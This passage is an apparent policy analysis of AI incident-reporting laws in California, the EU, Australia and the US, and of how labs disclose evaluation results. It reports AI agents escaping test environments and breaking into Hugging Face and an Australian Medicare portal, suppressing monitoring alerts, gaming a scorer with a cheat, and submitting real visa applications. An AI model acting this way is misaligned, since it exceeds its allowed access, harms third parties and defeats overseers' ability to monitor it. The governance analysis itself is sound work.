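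OpenAI's disclosure was still more useful to the public than a confidential report would have been, because outside experts could study it and ask questions. But when disclosure is voluntary, a company can choose which incidents to mention. Anthropic and Meta also announced that their agents had got into other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those cases either. When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes from test environments. KQED pointed out that other developers might have had incidents they had not disclosed.

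Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether companies obey the law. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A year with no reports could mean that nothing reportable happened, or that developers interpreted the threshold in their own favour. The yearly report will not show which is true, because it will cover only reported incidents.

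### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also asked for stricter security throughout development.

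Requiring developers to monitor for incidents would address a weakness in the existing law, since a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. But unless the state also lowered the reporting threshold, a company could detect every escape and still not have to report any of them to OES.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that small companies might struggle with compliance costs that large ones could absorb. SB 53's revenue threshold could prevent much of this problem if the new duties applied only to large developers.

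### The Attorney General's investigation

In September the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the break-in. He then served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. On November 16 he sued the company.

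The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. News accounts of the suit do not mention a claim that OpenAI failed to file an incident report under SB 53. The state is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices and up to $2,500 per proven violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued.

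The complaint also gives a rough idea of how much voluntary disclosure had left out. By the time of the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, which would mean the public had heard about no more than a third. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's claims. But if the numbers are right, officials learned of the other incidents only because they had started an investigation. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta, the company still hadn't given details of dozens of them.

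OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), its spokesperson said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The state's complaint cites an intrusion in June, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

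One incident in the complaint may fit SB 53 better than the Hugging Face break-in did. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened in ordinary use, the exclusion for tests would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the risk of catastrophe materially increased. Under SB 53's confidentiality rules, OpenAI could have filed a report about this without the public ever seeing it.

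The lawsuit could reveal more than an incident report would. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling first. Litigation is also a slow way to learn about a safety failure, and the state has the resources to use it only for the most serious cases.

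### The governor's recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, ordered state agencies on September 18 to recommend changes to the law. They were to find a way to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, among other tasks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Five weeks earlier, OES had told legislators that the Hugging Face incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

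On November 18, Newsom released the recommendations, which the state's Government Operations Agency had prepared in consultation with four outside experts and OES. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would make California's usual deadline shorter than New York's or Illinois's.

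None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on "full incident reporting". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also calls for California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It warns that early decisions, including how officials sort through incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years.

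The new definition will matter more than the new deadline. Under the old definition, OpenAI could have argued in July that it had nothing to report, even with a 48-hour limit. Adding loss of control without requiring an injury would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, but Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is almost as hard to define as deception. Under their proposal, either one could trigger a report, but neither would be required. A developer would also have to report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in dangerous areas such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. OpenAI would then have had to report to the state as soon as it knew that its models had got out, whether or not they had tried to deceive anyone.

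## Are the EU, Australia and the US Congress postponing AI incident reporting or tightening it?

While California's agencies worked on a wider reporting duty, other governments were also deciding what AI companies should have to report. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of its AI Act but left the start date for incident reporting unchanged. Australia's prime minister promised mandatory reporting in November, though the government has not introduced a bill yet. Members of the US Congress have proposed reporting duties broader than any state's, but Congress has passed none of them.

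### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident to national authorities, even if the system caused it only indirectly. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe. The company normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or involves a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. A company that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

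Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the amended *Article 113*, the reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Developers that already had models on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

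Article 55 sets no number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, does:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm

A report under the code also contains much more than California's "short and plain statement". The developer gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, the chain of events and its own response. It later adds an analysis of the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed.

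An attack like the one on Hugging Face seems to fit the five-day category. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. So a company could argue that it doesn't have to report to the AI Office about a model it is still training, even if that model has broken into someone else's computers.

Both duties require companies to inform officials. Neither article requires the officials to inform the public.

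### What the EU postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections define which systems are high-risk, set the standards they must meet and list most of their suppliers' obligations. Article 73 is in a different chapter and isn't on the list of postponed provisions.

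| Rule | Start date before the change | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Incident reports on systems in listed fields (Article 73) | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Incident reports on AI in most regulated products (Article 73) | August 2027 | August 2026 |
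| Incident reports on general-purpose models (Article 55) | August 2025 | August 2025 |

On paper, one reporting duty now starts a year earlier. The old version of Article 113, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces, delayed every obligation for AI in regulated products until August 2027. The new version delays only the three sections, so Article 73 applies from August 2026, the Act's general start date. The same interpretation appears in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

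Machinery is an exception because the Omnibus took AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime, so Article 73 no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028. The EU has therefore postponed incident reporting for machinery such as factory robots by up to a year.

The official reason for the wider delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The EU said that keeping the old dates could have significantly raised companies' costs. The lack of finished standards is a fair reason to delay the design requirements, since a company can't easily build to a standard that isn't finished. It would be a weaker reason to delay reporting, because a company can tell officials that its system has injured someone without a technical standard. But the company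 does need an authority to report to, and the EU said that many countries had been slow to set theirs up.

### Systems already on sale

Article 73 formally applies, but it may cover very few systems before December 2027. The EU's postponement includes the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could say that its product does not yet count as one.

The exemption for older systems creates a bigger gap. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. The wording exempts these systems from the whole Act except its bans on certain practices, so taken literally it also exempts them from incident reporting.

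Suppose a company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants in November 2027. In 2029 an employer finds that the tool has been rejecting qualified women, which breaches fundamental-rights law and would normally count as a serious incident. If the company has not significantly changed the design, it can argue that it does not have to report this. It can also keep selling the tool to new customers, because the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model once the company has lawfully sold one. The exemption has a fixed end date only for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

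The postponement therefore gives companies a reason to sell AI systems early and change them little afterwards. A court might rule that the reporting duty still applies to older systems, since the EU chose not to postpone that duty. But companies have a good argument against that reading, based on the text, and a company with an embarrassing failure has the most reason to use it.

The Commission has also been slow to explain the duty. The Act required it to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published draft guidance and a draft reporting form that September and took comments until November 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Its guidance on planning how to monitor systems after sale is due in September 2027, more than a year after companies must start reporting what that monitoring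 finds.

In other ways, the Omnibus made oversight stricter. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it must usually report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the national authority. This prevents a large developer from choosing to report to a lenient country. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises and fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. When the Office finds a breach, it must publish its decision and name the company, much as American bank regulators have had to publish enforcement orders since 1989. So the public could learn about incidents that led to a penalty, but probably not about those the Office handled informally.

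### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics

Australia had no comparable duty when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Early on June 19, after failing to get unpublished data from a health research agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to carry out its instructions without a password, then copied unpublished statistics and parts of the portal's internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The portal was one of at least four government systems that OpenAI's agents entered without permission,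 according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, after searching billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10. Between those dates, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

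The notice was an email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion nine days after the email.

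| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days |
| From that record to the email | 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

A legal deadline would have shortened only the second stage. Under a 15-day limit like California's, OpenAI would have had to send the email by August 27 instead of September 10. The agent's activity would still have gone unnoticed for almost eight weeks, and an earlier email could have sat in the wrong inbox too. A useful rule would therefore also require companies to monitor their agents and would name the office to contact.

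OpenAI's later conduct suggests that monitoring helps. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access, this time to a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

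OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated September 28, that it should have handled its response better. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They acknowledged that, for now, they decided whether to notify anyone.

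### What Australia has promised

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on November 10 that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. He told reporters that the recommendations included "mandatory AI company reporting" of misaligned behavior and cyber incidents.

The written recommendation is more cautious and is only for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a report from Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows AI incidents. Accepting it therefore doesn't commit the government to creating a duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date. Albanese went further in person, saying that the new protections would be part of an AI bill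 planned for 2027 and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. He also said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would require companies to notify the government properly.

Mandatory reporting in Australia is therefore a public promise by the prime minister, with no deadline, definition or bill. The timetable may also have slipped slightly. In September an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said the government wanted to introduce its AI safety bills before the end of the year and pass them in early 2027.

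If the law keeps the review's wording, it will cover more than the laws in California or the EU. The review recommends that reporting include misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, and does not specify that anyone must be hurt. It also recommends encouraging companies to report near misses, for example by giving legal protection to those that come forward. Albanese called the Medicare intrusion minor in privacy terms, so a rule limited to serious harm would probably have missed it. But when a reporter asked whether the intrusion would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

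The review also recommended exploring a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. OpenAI is not expected to face prosecution over the June incident. The federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government did not release the review's findings or the report itself, as Bot Mutiny notes, citing the Guardian. In the same announcement, it called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". Withholding some of the findings may be justified, since a detailed account could help attackers find other weak government websites. But the findings may also have been embarrassing, because officials had missed an email about a break-in for a day and a half. The public learned of that delay on November 23, after Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence and a minister presented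 it to parliament. In the emails and texts, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

This shows that a government can have its own failings to explain when an AI company reports an incident, even if it has never licensed or inspected the company. It does not prove that ministers were protecting themselves. Governments often keep security reviews confidential, and ministers would have had the same security reasons for doing so even if no official had made a mistake.

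### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The clearest federal proposal in the United States is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced in June 2026, before either the Hugging Face or the Medicare incident was public. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report a dangerous event within seven days of discovering it, and could send further details later.

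Developers would have to report:

- attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist being shut down
- theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them
- capabilities that could help someone attack critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own
- other risks, including those involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

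None of these requires a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. A developer whose weights were stolen would have to report the theft within seven days of discovering it, whereas California doesn't require a report until someone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted, since the models escaped the environment meant to contain them. The bill also covers dangerous capabilities that a developer discovers before anything has gone wrong.

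The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The states' laws have no similar deadline for officials. The notification requirement would make it harder for the department to keep a serious report to itself, although the public might still hear nothing. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов'язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026).

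The bill's weak point is that companies wouldn't have to report anything until the Commerce Department had designated models and developed reporting thresholds. Congress left similar work to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in its 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, and that law's reporting requirement still hasn't taken effect. The department would also have to consult AI developers about the thresholds. This is sensible because they know the technology, but it would give them a chance to argue for a narrower rule.

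### Other plans in Washington

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft also from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the ban would last three years. The draft's sponsors, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, wanted comments before introducing it.

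Whether that draft would tighten reporting depends on how it defines an incident. Companies in states without their own reporting law would have a new duty to report. But the draft uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and if it defined the term as narrowly as California does, its ban on state rules could prevent California from widening the state's definition.

Later proposals have concentrated on what happens after a failure. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That power would be of little use if officials didn't know that a model had gone wrong. In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic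 risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The White House has moved faster, though without a statute. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government.

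The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during training. Without a law that sets a penalty, compliance depends on how much a developer wants to stay on good terms with the government. That may be enough for a company that already wants to report, like Anthropic in this case, but it is less likely to work on a company with something to hide.

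### Twenty other jurisdictions

At least eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* have some provision on reporting serious incidents, though it may be only guidance or a proposal. Only 22% of the provisions the study found across all its subjects, including risk assessment and bans, were legally binding.

Existing reporting duties often belong to older systems set up for other purposes. For example, a bank might have to tell its supervisor that an AI model has disrupted its services, while the company that built the model doesn't have to tell anyone. The supervisor would then have no easy way to find out whether the same model had failed elsewhere.

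The study also found gaps that researchers had already found in the California and EU rules. Governments generally don't require companies to report near misses, and they have no procedure for combining small, related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. An agent that evades its controls once a week without hurting anyone may therefore never appear in an official report.

The study chose jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, so reluctance to expose a weak domestic firm does not explain these gaps well. Some of these jurisdictions may not want to annoy the foreign companies whose models they depend on. But many have started with the businesses they already regulate and have not yet imposed duties on the companies that build the models.

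## Does the same reluctance reach evaluation results?

A company can keep a poor evaluation result quiet more easily than an incident. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems and announced it before OpenAI did, but outsiders cannot notice a test that went badly inside a developer's laboratory. The developer also decides whether to run the test, how many times to run it and how hard to try to make the model misbehave.

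Publishing the details of a test can do harm, though not by causing bank runs and hardly ever through the Hirshleifer effect, in which news removes the chance to insure against a risk. An account of how testers got past a model's safeguards may help a criminal do the same, and an account of how a company trains its models may help its competitors. Officials also feel less pressure to publish because nothing has gone wrong yet, so there is no victim to warn.

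### How a reporting duty can discourage testing

Suppose the law makes Norwell, the hypothetical maker of the drug-ordering agent, publish whatever its tests find, but leaves it to decide how much to test. The agent disables its monitor in 1.5% of runs, or 3 in 200, though Norwell doesn't know this yet. The chance that n runs will show the fault at least once is:

1 − 0.985ⁿ

That is 95% for 200 runs and 26% for 20. Suppose also that finding the fault before release saves Norwell $600,000 in repairs and refunds, while publishing it costs $1 million in lost sales. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, Norwell can expect roughly these gains and losses:

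| Test runs | Chance of finding the fault | With no duty to publish | With a duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | $570,000 gain | $380,000 loss |
| 20 | 26% | $160,000 gain | $100,000 loss |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The duty changes Norwell's best choice from testing thoroughly to not testing, and the hospitals get the same faulty agent with no warning. Real companies have other reasons to test, such as lawsuits and customers who ask for results, so few would stop altogether. Cutting 200 runs to 20 is more tempting, because outsiders are less likely to notice.

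If a minimum standard requires 200 runs of every such agent, Norwell can't avoid bad news by testing less. Requiring companies to publish the number of runs also helps, because a clean record over 20 runs is weak evidence. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

Arnold and Llerena warn of this incentive and recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise their findings, so that a careful company doesn't suffer for what it uncovers. They favour reporting on a regular schedule rather than before each release, since a release date gives a company a reason to rush.

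### What companies must report now

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

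Risk assessments of the models a company uses internally go to the state instead. Large developers must send Cal OES, California's Office of Emergency Services, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ..." every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office collects these summaries in confidence through its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which quotes the requirement.

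A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 does require the published framework to cover internal use, and a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely sets its own minimum standard. If Norwell were big enough for the law to apply, it could commit to only 20 runs in its framework and then carry them out.

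The state may not be able to do much with the summaries either. The federal government is usually better placed to act on a national security threat, and Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from passing on internal-use assessments.

The EU comes closer to a minimum standard. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document their attempts to make the models fail. "State of the art" is vague, but it would give officials grounds to object if a developer ran a test 20 times while others ran it 200 times. Developers that have signed the code of practice must also send the AI Office a model report with their risk assessment and test results by the time the model goes on the market, but the public gets a summary at most.

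American officials might eventually learn about American models from European authorities. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act allows those authorities to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

### Early access in Britain and the United States

Governments also test some models themselves. In August 2024 the American AI safety institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute has had similar access. The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

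This access depends on developers' goodwill. A House of Commons committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

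The institutes have published some unflattering results. Their joint November 2024 report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet found that testers could routinely get round the safeguards they tested. The report left out the prompts that worked, which would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

Other statements are much less specific. In late November 2026 the British institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The government published the letter, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the passages Burnham read to MPs. These passages mention that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, but they include no company names or test results.

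An institute that tests by invitation has a reason to be discreet, because a developer can stop sharing its models. Prescott argued that banks would confide less in examiners who published more, but a bank can't turn its examiner away. The institutes also don't license developers, so they have less reason than a bank supervisor to fear blame and more reason to fear losing access. That makes some self-censorship plausible, though it isn't evidence that either institute has suppressed a result.

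### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked at its offices for six days in total. Their findings were unflattering. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the hacking test, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

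OpenAI controlled the investigation mainly by limiting its scope, which excluded the company's own safeguards and response. The investigators also wrote that they had focused "mostly" on July 7–13, the seven days that Greenblatt says OpenAI defined as part of the incident. Mission Local reported a longer period of 18 days.

The researchers also had to rely heavily on an OpenAI model to read the agents' logs, although that model had played a small part in the incident. They could not question the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not access it either.

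Within these limits, OpenAI left most of the text alone. According to the statement at the start of the investigators' report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they pointed out.

Mission Local reports no reason from OpenAI for the limits, and the company did not respond to its request for comment. Wanting to protect an unreleased model would explain why outsiders couldn't question it, but not why they couldn't judge the company's response. Legal risk is a likelier reason for that, since a published finding that the safeguards were poor could have helped anyone who sued. California sued less than three months after the report came out.

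METR had asked for deeper investigations than this. A month earlier, the technology news site The Decoder reported METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A central question would be how training and working conditions had produced the agents' "motives".

OpenAI has since agreed to broader access. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms:

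- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

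Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The terms are still useful because a company that wants to hide a bad finding would have to call it confidential, and Apollo could then tell readers that something important was missing.

Companies don't always resist embarrassing findings. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in which outside researchers spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, and METR published a report on each.

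### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic gave METR much longer, about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. It was evaluating the whole company's progress more than any one model. The speed of that progress matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to check each one before using it to build the next.

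METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Rodriguez writes that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

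Readers can't check that 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

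The second reason is serious. If a technique is doubling the speed of research, publishing it could spread the problem to every competitor. But withholding it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

It is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from officials who would keep it secret. The House of Commons committee that had called for new AI laws asked Anthropic for the full report in November, and the company refused on December 4. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave the same two reasons and called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good case for not publishing something did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and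 he asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but its refusal letter does not mention them.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. METR wrote in its review that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading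 indicators in the private version.

The number 2 mattered because Anthropic had set it as a threshold. Rodriguez explains that by the time AI lets the company make two years of progress in one, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. A figure of 1.97 is below the threshold, and a company that suspects its estimate is too high can honestly say it hasn't reached 2. But readers of the public report couldn't tell how close Anthropic was, or that it thought it might already have passed the threshold.

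The August report was also out of date when it appeared, since it covered events only up to July 15, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The reasons for the redactions don't explain the August wording. Reading "about 2" instead of "less than 2" would teach a competitor almost nothing about how to speed up its research. Anthropic may have been confident in its estimate, or it may have preferred wording that put the estimate below its own threshold.

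Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, had a different problem. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions. As with Norwell's 20 test runs, a company can report the result of a weak survey truthfully and still have learned very little.

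No law required Anthropic to give METR access, and without METR's visit the public would not know about the gap between the two versions. A developer that refused access would have avoided the bad headlines. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as disclosure is voluntary, the companies that share the most will face the most scrutiny. Voluntary outside access therefore penalises the companies that look hardest for problems, as does a duty to report without a minimum standard of testing.

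### Should the test itself be secret?

There is a better case for keeping a test secret from the company that has to take it. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, asked whether regulators should show banks the models used in stress tests. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system". Banks complained that under secrecy they could prepare as well as possible and still fail.

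In Leitner and Williams's model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank passes the test if it chooses the safe asset, or if the regulator's estimate for the risky one is above a set threshold. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from that choice only if the asset would keep enough of its value in a crisis.

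If the bank can see the regulator's estimate in advance, it buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows that the estimate is too optimistic. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to weigh its chances. Let P be the probability of passing, u the bank's gain if it passes and c its cost if it fails. The bank buys the risky asset only if:

P × u ≥ (1 − P) × c

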